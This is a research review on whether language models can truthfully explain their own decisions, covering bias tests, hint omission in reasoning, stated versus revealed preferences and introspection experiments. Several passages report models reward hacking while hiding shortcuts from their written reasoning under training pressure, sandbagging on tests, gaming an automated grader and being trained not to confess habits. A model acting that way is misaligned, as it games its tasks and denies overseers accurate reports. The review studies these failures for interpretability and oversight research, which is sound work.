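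Bai and colleagues then gave GPT-4 less direct tests. In one, it had to assign each word in a list to one of two groups. In one example, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". In another test, it wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to choose Julia for weddings and Ben for management. Across eight models from 2023 and 2024, each type of test found significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

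The decision tests are more convincing than the word-association tests. A model that has to assign every word to one of two groups may produce a familiar stereotype because the task seems to call for one, even if that stereotype doesn't affect its other answers. Decisions about workshops are closer to what people ask models to do. The models refused about 20% of the decision tasks and none of the word-association tasks, which suggests that the effect of their training against bias depends partly on whether a request looks sensitive.

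However, neither test asks the model to explain its decisions. When GPT-4 rejects a sexist statement, it is making a claim about women, not about how it makes decisions. The results show that a model's stated views are a poor guide to its choices, but they don't show that it would explain those choices wrongly. To test that, a researcher could swap the names on Julia's and Ben's profiles, see whether the recommendation changed, and ask the model whether gender had affected it.

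### Omission, ignorance and concealment

Nisbett and Wilson thought people failed to mention influences because they did not know about them. When a model's explanation omits an influence, we can't simply infer that the model lacked information about it. The model may have had the information but left it out as irrelevant, or it may have been trained not to mention it. Different evidence would support each of these possibilities.

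| Why the explanation leaves the feature out | Evidence that would support this |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the information | Asked whether the feature changed its answer, it says yes equally often when it did and when it did not |
| The model treats the feature as irrelevant | It reports the influence correctly when someone asks for every influence, however small |
| Training taught the model not to mention it | An earlier version mentioned it, and similar training without the penalty leaves the mentions in place |

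A capable model is unlikely to miss a hint that is a sentence in the prompt. But, as with the order of the applications, the model may have no information about the hint's effect on its answer. A model that writes "the professor believes B, and my own analysis agrees" has clearly processed the opinion, but may be unable to detect that it would have answered C without it.

Some omissions are hard to attribute to ignorance. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logical puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so it could evidently detect and discuss hints. Perhaps it has to address a misleading hint because the hint conflicts with the rest of its reasoning, while a hint that leads to the right answer seems to need no comment. The model would then be leaving out helpful hints because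 they seemed irrelevant, although the rates alone don't establish this.

Repeated sampling provides another way to look for information that a single explanation leaves out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a group of $k$ would mention the hint, counting only responses in which the hint had changed the answer. If $c$ of $n$ such responses mention it, the chance is

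$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction after the minus sign is the chance that all $k$ responses leave out the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the result for Google's small model Gemma 3 4B was close to 0.9 with 16 responses, while the two other models stayed below 0.5. Extra responses made little difference for the black squares and the attached data.

Even a low rate of mentions could produce the 0.9. If the rate were the same for every question, 13% per response would be enough, since $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. Someone who read only one explanation would still usually learn nothing about the professor. But the result does show that Gemma could sometimes mention the hint, so its usual omission of the hint wasn't due to a complete inability to mention it. The results for the squares are harder to interpret, because a model that lacked the information and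 a model that consistently left it out would be indistinguishable here.

The same paper also found that a hint can influence a model's answer by shaping its reasoning, even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. After reading the doctor's opinion, the hospital's model might focus on Ellen's strengths, and this one-sided comparison might lead it to recommend her. Its explanation would be partly grounded, because the comparison helped produce the choice, but it wouldn't mention that the doctor's opinion had led the model to focus on her strengths.

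### What training can remove

The clearest evidence that training can suppress disclosure comes from Google. Its models sometimes earn the reward for a training task in a way the developers did not intend. A program might, for example, pass a test without doing what the test is meant to check. The company estimated what happens to a model's written reasoning when training puts pressure directly on the reasoning as well as the solutions.

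Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives results from a small training run that was not part of any production model, so they don't describe how Google trained Gemini 4 Argon itself. During the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

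If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. Of these, 89 would have appeared in the reasoning at the start and 80 at the end. Someone who counted shortcut-related words would have thought the problem was shrinking, even though the number of unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

Google also reports a comparable run in which the reward process no longer had access to the reasoning. The frequency of shortcut-related words stayed roughly constant in that run, so pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, probably caused the decline. The model had also mentioned most of its shortcuts at the start, so it was not generally unable to report them.

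It is less clear whether the trained model still had the information it no longer wrote down. Training may have removed only the words, or it may have favoured ways of finding shortcuts that involved less explicit planning. A researcher could ask the final model, in a setting unlike that training run, whether it took a shortcut in a given solution. Correct answers would suggest that it had kept the information, although the model might also recognize a shortcut by reading its solution, as an outsider could. Incorrect answers would be less informative, because a model that had learned to deny shortcuts in every setting would look the same as one that could not detect them. Evidence from the model's internals might help distinguish these cases.

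Training can make a kind of wording rarer whether or not the model represents anyone as being misled. Google's result therefore doesn't require a desire to deceive, even though the word "concealment" can suggest one.

Penalizing a disclosure in a model's final answers can also suppress it in the model's reasoning. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes an experiment with puzzles about which objects set off a detector. The experimenters penalized the word "detector" only in the final answer, to see whether it would disappear from the reasoning too. The note's title indicates that this can happen. A company that trains a model not to mention ethnicity in its answers might therefore also make the model less likely to mention it in its reasoning, even when an applicant's name has affected the choice.

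Outsiders rarely know enough about a model's training to rule out that the model learned to leave an influence out of its explanations. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the process that assigns rewards. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. The exposure doesn't show that the rewards discouraged any particular disclosure. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the two models in the anchoring study. When it failed to report an anchor that had moved its estimate, the results don't show whether it lacked the information or had learned not to give it.

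## Stated and actual decision weights in trained models

A model that leaves a hint out of its explanation might still report the hint's influence correctly if asked a more precise question. Morris and colleagues had put such a question to people by listing nine attributes of a home or film and asking how much each had mattered. Plunkett and colleagues put the same kind of question to two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They also chose the models' preferences, which nobody can do with people.

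### Preferences that nobody stated

The researchers began with 100 characters, each making one kind of purchase, such as Macbeth choosing a condo or Thor a refrigerator. Each purchase involved five attributes, and the researchers drew a weight for each attribute at random from −100 to 100. Because weights could be negative, Macbeth might want a small condo with low ceilings. The researchers then generated 50 pairs of options for each character, worked out which option the weights favoured, and fine-tuned both models on the resulting 5,000 choices. Each training example described two options and gave the character's choice, without any weights or reasons.

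Each model then made 50 new choices for every character, each in a fresh context window, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the decision weights behind those choices. The estimates correlated with the weights the researchers had drawn at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the fine-tuning had largely taught the models to use the drawn weights.

To get the reported weights, they showed a model two more condos and asked it to imagine choosing between them as a character such as Macbeth, but to state only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They did this ten times per character, again in fresh context windows, and averaged the answers.

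The fine-tuned models might have got some answers right by common sense, because fine-tuning had not completely replaced their ordinary preferences and a model could have guessed the ones that remained. The researchers therefore asked the original models, which had not seen the 5,000 choices, the same question and compared their answers with the fine-tuned models' revealed weights.

| Correlation of reported with revealed weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
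|---|---|---|
| Original model describing the fine-tuned model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned model describing its own | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the model already had | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Before any training in reporting, the 95% intervals for the fine-tuned models' reports were 0.47 to 0.62 and 0.42 to 0.59, so these models' lead over the original models is very unlikely to be due to chance.

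With a correlation of 0.54, many reports would still be wrong. If the stated and actual weights followed bell curves centered on zero, a stated weight would have the right sign about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% at a correlation of 0.74. Most of the sign errors would be on attributes that hardly mattered, but someone who wanted to know whether Macbeth liked high ceilings could not rely on a single answer.

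### What random weights rule out

Nisbett and Wilson's account predicts that reports will fail for arbitrary rules, because no causal theory implies that Macbeth dislikes space. Before fine-tuning, the models were in much the same position as the observers in the job-applicant experiment. They had a description of the situation and a good idea of what people usually want, but could infer almost nothing about the weights from these. The fine-tuned models reported the weights far more accurately, so the prediction is wrong in this setting.

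Ordinary preferences would have been a much weaker test of introspection. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured which tasks twenty models from ten providers chose when they had to perform the task they picked, and all twenty had similar preferences. A model could therefore describe its own preferences fairly well by describing those of language models in general.

However, the question named all five attributes, so the models only had to report how much each one counted. The hospital's model would have a harder task in explaining its preference for odd reference numbers, because it would have to identify reference numbers as a factor without anyone suggesting them.

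Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to sort five-word strings by simple rules, such as whether the string contained the word "lizard". GPT-3 learned to apply ten of these rules with more than 90% accuracy, even on examples designed to mislead it. But when asked to state the rule in its own words, it failed on all 200 attempts. The researchers then trained it on correct explanations of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. For seven of the ten, it still never stated the rule correctly.

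GPT-3 did somewhat better when it only had to pick the right rule from two. It beat chance on about half of the ten rules, and on nine after training on similar questions. The general practitioners who picked out their own bar charts also only had to recognize their rule. A person or model that can't describe its own behaviour may still be able to choose the right description.

Sherburn and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could state 72% of rules, compared with 7% for GPT-3, from labelled examples in the prompt and without fine-tuning. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone who read the examples could have worked out the rule, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish introspection from a likely continuation of the text. Still, a model's capability probably matters. When Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with characters on open models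 from the Qwen3 family, only the largest learned to report its new preferences accurately.

### What the reports leave open

Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether their models introspected. Causal bypassing could also explain the accurate reports.

Similar doubts apply to earlier work by Betley and colleagues, *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), on which the experiment builds. They fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour that showed a broad tendency, such as seeking or avoiding risk, and found that the models could describe the tendency even though neither the training examples nor the prompt named it. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to take risks may also have trained it to call itself a risk-taker.

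A model could plausibly learn to describe a tendency like boldness through imitation. The training text contains many bold characters who also describe themselves as bold, so a model that learned to imitate such a character would learn the description along with the behaviour. This explanation is less plausible for Macbeth's condo preferences, since no familiar type of person weighs the features of a condo in that particular way.

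However, a simpler mechanism can link a model's answers to its reports about them. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to respond to prompts with randomly assigned words. The model could then predict those words when asked "What will my first word likely be?", a question that did not appear in its training. The paper attributes this to a learned association between the prompt and the word, which led the model to give the same word when a question about itself contained the prompt.

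Association of this kind can't fully account for the reported weights. The models had learned to answer "A" or "B", not to state a numerical weight for ceiling height, so the information from 50 choices had to be combined into a general preference. But this could have happened during fine-tuning, and the model could later have looked up the result as a stored fact about Macbeth. Similarly, a person who studied 50 of a friend's purchases could say what the friend cared about without any insight into their own mind.

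Singh and colleagues accept that the experiment controls well for guessing from the prompt, but object that it doesn't show whether the model monitored a decision or retrieved a fact about itself. The weights are also stable traits, so a correct report of them may not show how the model made a particular decision. If the model chose an unusual condo because of the order of the options, its usual weights would not explain that choice.

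### Preferences that no researcher installed

The fine-tuned models had learned consistent preferences over attributes that the question then listed. Models making ordinary decisions may be harder to describe. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical diagnoses, examining how much more weight a model gave to missing an illness than to raising a false alarm.

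Suppose a model thinks a patient is ill with probability $p$. If a missed illness costs $c_{FN}$ and a false alarm costs $c_{FP}$, then calling the patient healthy has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$, and calling the patient ill has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. With only these two options, a model that minimized expected cost would diagnose illness when

$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

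If missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging it is a 20% probability. The models could also defer the decision, which carried its own penalty. Yamin and colleagues asked each model for its probabilities and decisions separately, then worked out which penalties for misses, false alarms and deferrals best explained the decisions. These fitted penalties serve as the revealed weights. The researchers also asked the models to state their penalties, both in general and for particular patients.

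The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The table gives the share of decisions that each set of costs predicted.

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the patient | Costs fitted to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
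| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. Llama's stated costs described its decisions almost as well as the fitted costs did, but mainly because even the fitted costs described them poorly. For the other models, the difference in fit is too large to attribute to that advantage alone.

The models' stated weights tended to exaggerate how much more a missed illness counted than a false alarm in their decisions. This would be expected if the models were repeating the conventional view that doctors should above all avoid missing a disease. Yamin and colleagues did not ask an outside observer to guess the weights, so the resemblance to Nisbett and Wilson's account is only suggestive.

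A single inaccurate number could also have caused much of the mismatch between the models' stated weights and their decisions. In some tasks the models deferred almost every time, as if deferring carried almost no penalty. A model that did this but reported a substantial penalty for deferring would appear to misdescribe nearly all its decisions, even if it correctly reported how it weighed the two kinds of error against each other.

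The models' decisions also depended on the prompt. When the prompt included each model's own probability estimate along with the patient's details, the models deferred less often and the fitted costs changed. A model may therefore state costs that match its decisions under one prompt but be marked wrong because they don't match its decisions under another.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that such details can determine whether a model's stated values appear to match its choices at all. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, mattered more, and ranked 16 values from the answers. They then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which measures agreement in the order of items but not the distances between them.

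When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a value every time, its stated and revealed rankings correlated at about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer that the values were equal or that it depended, and the researchers excluded those answers from the ranking. Forcing a choice had apparently made weak preferences look firm. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and for many models the correlation fell to around zero or below.

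Neither 0.2 nor 0.7 is simply the accuracy of Llama's self-reports, because a model's statement that truthfulness matters more than privacy may express a view about ethics rather than predict what the model would do. Newell and Shanks similarly criticized the studies of experts. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute in a particular choice.

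### Training models to report accurately

Nisbett and Wilson left open whether coaching could make people's reports more accurate. Coaching people is difficult partly because the coach doesn't know their actual decision weights and has to estimate them from each person's choices. A researcher who has trained a model on a hundred sets of decision weights can tell it half of them and test how accurately it reports the rest.

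Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned their models a second time, using correct reports for 50 of the characters, and tested them on the other 50. They then swapped the two groups. The average correlation between stated and learned weights rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The correct reports gave the weights the researchers had originally drawn, which differed slightly from those the models had learned. A model that stated the drawn weights perfectly for the test characters would therefore have scored only 0.84 or 0.87, not far above the trained models' scores.

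People choosing between homes had similar averages, 0.80 and 0.86, but they had no training in reporting and were describing their own existing preferences. The most comparable figures for models are the untrained 0.46 and 0.40, which are lower than both of those averages and the 0.57 for people choosing films. Even this comparison is rough, because Morris and colleagues averaged a separate correlation for each person, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled the weights of all the characters.

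The training might have improved the reports without giving the models better access to their preferences. It could have taught them how to use the scale from −100 to 100 and to stop adjusting their answers towards common sense, since the correct reports so often contradicted it. But if Macbeth was among the test characters, a model couldn't have learned what he wanted from either lesson. That information must already have been in the model, and the training made it easier to report.

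The models' reports of preferences they already had are harder to attribute to introspection, because a good general theory could also explain them. Plunkett and colleagues tested these reports with 100 characters who had not appeared in the fine-tuning, asking, for instance, which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. Unlike the random weights used in fine-tuning, these weights came from the model's own ideas about what such a character would like, so anyone with similar ideas could have predicted them. The training reports contained only random weights, so they can't have taught the models what shoppers usually want. But they may have taught the models to express ideas about shoppers that they already had. An outside model with the same training might have improved just as much.

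Training on explanations carries a further risk, because the correct explanations describe how the model behaved before training, and training may change that behaviour. A model could then learn to describe its former behaviour accurately, or that of a typical model, while acting differently. *Introspective Coupling* reports a direct test of this. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B exam questions with hints and trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. They took the correct explanations from the original model's behaviour, then looked at new questions on which the trained model behaved differently from the original.

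On these questions, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time. In similar experiments, the figure was 82% for moral judgments about people's stories and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. If the model had only learned a theory from the training explanations, it should have kept describing the original behaviour.

The researchers also trained the model to answer nonsense questions, about which it could have had no prior beliefs, but gave it no explanations of those answers. It correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from these questions 90.5% of the time. A model that had received the same explanation training but had not seen the nonsense questions predicted this behaviour at chance.

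These results depended on a penalty the researchers added during training to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Without this penalty, the model's behaviour changed more, and its explanations described its original behaviour better than its current behaviour. Training on even accurate explanations can therefore teach a model to repeat an outdated account of itself, and a user who reads only the explanations could not tell that the account was outdated.

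Training can also help when a model has learned to deny what it does. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave many copies of Llama 3.3 70B different habits, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra network weights that they could add to any copy, to make each copy describe its own habit. They tested it on 56 other models that had worrying habits and had been trained not to confess to them. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 described their habit correctly in at least some responses. An AI investigator that could use the adapter identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

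The adapter's descriptions were less reliable than the figure of 50 out of 56 might suggest. When the researchers applied it to two models that deliberately performed badly on certain tests, 33.0% of the responses mentioned such behaviour, but so did 15.8% of the responses from comparable models without this habit. Another model had learned dozens of ways to please an automated grader. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52, compared with 2 without it, but its responses never mentioned trying to please the grader.

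Shenoy and colleagues also tested whether the adapter could reveal habits that were present before its own training began. When they added either of two habits to a model after training the adapter, between 22% and 26% of responses described the habit. When the original model had the habit throughout the adapter's training, the share fell to between 8% and 10%. The hospital would face the second situation if its model had acquired a bias before any training in self-report. Plunkett and colleagues' models became better at reporting preferences they already had, but a general theory could have predicted those preferences.

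## Whether a model knows its own rule better than an outsider

Plunkett and colleagues' fine-tuned models described their own preferences much better than the original models did, but the original models had never seen any of the choices. An outsider that had read fifty of Macbeth's choices between condos might have done just as well. Nisbett and Wilson's criterion requires a comparison with outsiders who have a fair chance of getting the answer right.

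### Choosing the outsider

Researchers can compare a model with several kinds of outsider. Each one helps to rule out a different explanation of an accurate self-report.

| Outsider | Explanation ruled out if the model does better | How the comparison can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A person who knows the task | The model relied on common human beliefs | The model may simply know more about AI systems |
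| A simple program that sees only the prompt | Obvious cues in the wording gave the answer away | A better program might find subtler cues |
| A different model | The model relied on knowledge that most models share | The other model may be less capable |
| A different model trained on the first one's behaviour | The training examples were enough | The other model may need more examples |
| A very similar model | Similar training was enough | A near copy may work out the answer in the same way |

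The experiments below use models and simple programs, which can answer thousands of questions cheaply.

A model can look introspective when it isn't if the outsider is at a disadvantage. Suppose the hospital's model reads both nurses' full applications, while the outsider reads summaries without the reference numbers. The outsider can't name the reference numbers as a cause, so the model could beat it without any introspection. An outsider can also be too powerful to beat, for instance if it is allowed to run the hospital's model on edited applications.

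### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward* (2025), the best-known experiment of this kind, Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models to predict features of their own responses. For example, a model had to imagine being asked for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and give the second letter of its response. If it would have said "Togo", the correct answer was "o". In other questions, it had to predict whether it would give an even number, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. It had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

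The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 correct answers about its own behaviour. They then fine-tuned a different model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on kinds of prompt that neither had seen in this training.

| Model making the prediction | Correct about Llama 70B | Correct about GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
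| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama's answers much less accurately than Llama predicted its own. Because each model predicted itself better than the other could, a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training examples probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000. GPT-3.5, however, predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points better than the outsiders did.

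The models also seemed to have information that their training examples lacked. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter of its answer is then "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. The training examples gave only the most likely letter, but on a task of this kind Llama's predicted probabilities were off by 8.7 percentage points on average. With the same kind of training on another model's answers, the error was 21.3 points.

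These results are good evidence that a model can know something about its own outputs that an equally trained outsider doesn't, but much weaker evidence that it knows the reasons for them. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its response internally and then reports the letter, which it can do without knowing why it would say "Togo". The hospital's model could likewise predict that it would choose Rosa without knowing that the reason was her odd reference number.

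The model might still discover the reason by simulating the choice with an even reference number, but it, or someone questioning it, would have to think of changing the number. The simulation would also have to work for realistic decisions, but Binder and colleagues' models struggled with anything long or complicated. The models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or detect when their answers were biased towards a particular opinion.

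### When the outsider is a close relative

Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and design, and this alone might make a model's answers match its own behaviour better than they match the other model's. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore looked for this advantage between nearly identical models.

They tested 21 open models without fine-tuning. They compared the probabilities each model gave to pairs of sentences that differed in one small respect, such as a single word that made one ungrammatical. They then asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model can consult its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a closely related model. Some of the related models differed only in the random numbers from which their training started.

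In simplified form, the analysis fits

$$r_{AB} = a + b\,s_{AB} + c\,m_{AB}$$

where $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between model A's answers and model B's probabilities, and $s_{AB}$ measures how similar the two models' probabilities are. The last term, $m_{AB}$, is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. Privileged access would make $c$ positive. The researchers found that A's answers matched B's probabilities better when the models were more similar, but there was no extra benefit when they were the same model. A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result.

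This doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues, whose models were also poor at predicting themselves before training. In the grammar experiment, a model's own answers and probabilities never correlated above 0.25, so there was little self-knowledge to explain. But Song and colleagues' objection still applies to the earlier experiment, because Binder and colleagues didn't control for similarity between models. A close relative of Llama, trained on the same 30,000 examples, might have predicted Llama almost as well as Llama predicted itself.

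*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did test closely related models, although on a different task. The researchers took patterns from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, inserted each one into a model's input, and trained that model to describe the text that produces the pattern, such as names of cities. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when describing its own patterns. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0, and the less closely related Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

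The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, partly because it needed an extra component to translate the smaller model's patterns into its own activations, which are longer lists of numbers. When the researchers trained this component in advance, the score rose to 74.1. But the larger model remained well behind on another test that used complete activations instead of isolated patterns, so the need for translation did not fully explain its lower score.

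Llama-3-8B's tie with Llama-3.1-8B is hard to interpret because the two models are closely related. If your identical twin can guess which dessert you will order by asking herself what she would like, you may still have consulted your own tastes when choosing. Similarly, Llama-3-8B may have succeeded because it could treat the patterns much as Llama-3.1-8B would. The tie does show that another model can describe Llama-3.1-8B accurately.

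### From answers to causes

Li and colleagues also ran a test closer to the hospital manager's question. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether removing a hint from an exam question would change Qwen's answer, and what the new answer would be. Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Without training, Qwen got both right 8.9% of the time. Qwen's advantage over Llama was in identifying a cause of its own answer, but it might have identified that cause by simulation, answering the question again without the hint and comparing the results.

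*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage for causes that no researcher had planted. The researchers looked for odd behaviour in models' responses to prompts, mostly from real users, then edited the prompts to find out what had caused it. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names had apparently caused the error.

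They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how such edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. In each case, the outsider did as well as the model itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the conversation, did about as well as Qwen.

The two studies used almost the same pair of models, so their results probably differ because of the task. A model may be able to simulate a one-letter exam answer in a single run of its network. It would have much more trouble simulating how an edit changes the content of a long response across many attempts. This explanation fits the trouble Binder and colleagues' models had with stories, but the studies differ in other ways too, and neither tests it directly.

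Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, compared explanations instead of predictions. Models judged cases described by a few features, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their judgments. Another model then predicted how the first would judge a similar case, both with and without the explanation. If its accuracy is $a_0$ without the explanation and $a_1$ with it, the explanation's score is

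$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors, so it scores 33%. The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The original explanations had average scores between 30.2% and 35.9% across five families of models. They scored higher than the substitutes in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

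The substitutes were therefore 88% to 95% as useful as the originals. Most of the explanations' usefulness seems to have come from a shared sense of which features matter, and only a small part from something specific to the model. Even that small part may be an overestimate, because the unrelated model was explaining its own answer and might have done better if it had explained the first model's. Closely related models might have done better still, but the researchers excluded them.

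Blandfort and Pawar come closest to repeating the job-applicant result with models. They measured how often 12 models did things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. For each of nine such evaluations, they asked each model to predict how its own rate would vary between situations, and then asked it the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlations between the predictions and the model's measured behaviour.

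| Information available | Model about itself | Model about AI agents in general | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models about themselves) |
| Record of the model's behaviour in other situations | 0.19 | Not reported | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models about themselves) |

The models had almost no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. When they were given the exact test questions, their answers about themselves correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). When they were given only a description, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The hospital manager might therefore get a less biased answer by asking how often AI models in general defer to a senior doctor's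 opinion.

Models behave alike in many situations, so self-knowledge can add little to predictions of what they will do. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in exam performance between subjects was specific to a model. In some tests with longer tasks, the share was about 97%, which left much more room for self-knowledge to help. However, the models making predictions were given only the beginning of these tasks, which makes their failure less surprising.

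Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report something its network computes in a single run, but that no single run contains information about how often the model behaves a certain way across many situations. This would help explain why Binder and colleagues found an advantage for single answers. It fits less well with Plunkett and colleagues' results, because their models could report decision weights, which also show up only across many choices.

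An August 2026 forum post criticizes the introspection experiments on that forum for leaving out the observer group. That may be true of the posts it surveys, but every study described so far in this section includes an outsider for comparison, and Binder and colleagues first published theirs in 2024. The post was drafted by an AI, reports no experimental data, and promotes a protocol that its human author helped to design. It sensibly recommends reporting accuracy alongside any difference between the model and the outsider, since the two can tie by both doing well or both doing badly.

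### What the text gives away

Some apparent successes at introspection need no access to the model's internals. A language model's temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* counts it as introspection when a model writes a sentence about elephants and correctly judges from that sentence whether its temperature is high.

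Song and colleagues, in the paper with the thermometer example, repeated this test with four models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when told to write a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it, and no better than chance. The test was hard because a program applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the activations contain no direct record of it. The models' failure therefore reveals little about their access to states inside the network.

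The experiment supports Song and colleagues' case for making privileged access part of the definition of introspection. They want introspective reports because these could replace outside evaluators. If an outsider can reach the same conclusion from the same text with no more computation, asking the model has no such advantage. Read strictly, though, their definition seems to exclude even Binder and colleagues' result, which Song and colleagues cite as evidence of privileged access. Anyone who can ask Llama for the second letter of its response can instead give it the original prompt and read the letter, with no more computation.

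Singh and colleagues similarly scrutinized two leading tests. In one, known as biofeedback, researchers label sentences according to the activations they produce in a model, then show the model some labelled sentences and ask it to label a new one. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the text did equally well, so success doesn't necessarily require the model to monitor its activations. When they changed the labels so that the meaning of the text no longer predicted them, the models' accuracy fell close to chance.

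If a simple classifier that reads only the prompt matches the model's accuracy, the test was too easy, but the model may still have used its activations. Unless someone tampers with the network, the prompt fully determines its activations, so anyone who could run the network could recover every label from the text. The comparison is informative only because the classifier is too simple to reproduce what the network computes.

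The other test, which Lindsey used with Claude models, does involve tampering. A researcher adds a pattern representing some concept to the model's activations and asks whether the model notices an injected thought. The prompt alone can't reveal the answer. But when Singh and colleagues also tampered with some of the prompts, three open models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. The models may have noticed something odd without recognizing that it was in their activations. The Claude models might have done better, but Singh's team couldn't repeat the original experiment on them.

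### Reports that would fit another system

Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that even an accurate self-report can be based on the wrong kind of information. Someone who feels a headache can be wrong about its cause, but can't sensibly wonder whether the headache is somebody else's. Someone who sees a flushed face in a shop window and concludes "I look ill" might be looking at another person. Zakharova thinks models' self-reports are like the second case, because they are based on public text that would equally support a judgment about another system.

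This describes the temperature reports well, along with the generic predictions that Blandfort and Pawar found. It is less convincing for Binder and colleagues' models, since an outsider with the same examples did much worse. Zakharova could reply that a model might simulate its own network without representing that network as itself. Better predictions would then show that the model had special information, but not that it had self-knowledge in her sense.

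*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives a reason to think a model might have useful information about itself and still not use it when writing in the first person. Models learn mostly from text by other writers, so "I" in that text almost never refers to the model. When a model continues a Reddit comment that begins "When I try to examine my visual perception, I", it should predict what the commenter would write, whatever is happening in its own network. A model that describes its own rule no better than an outsider does might therefore still have the information.

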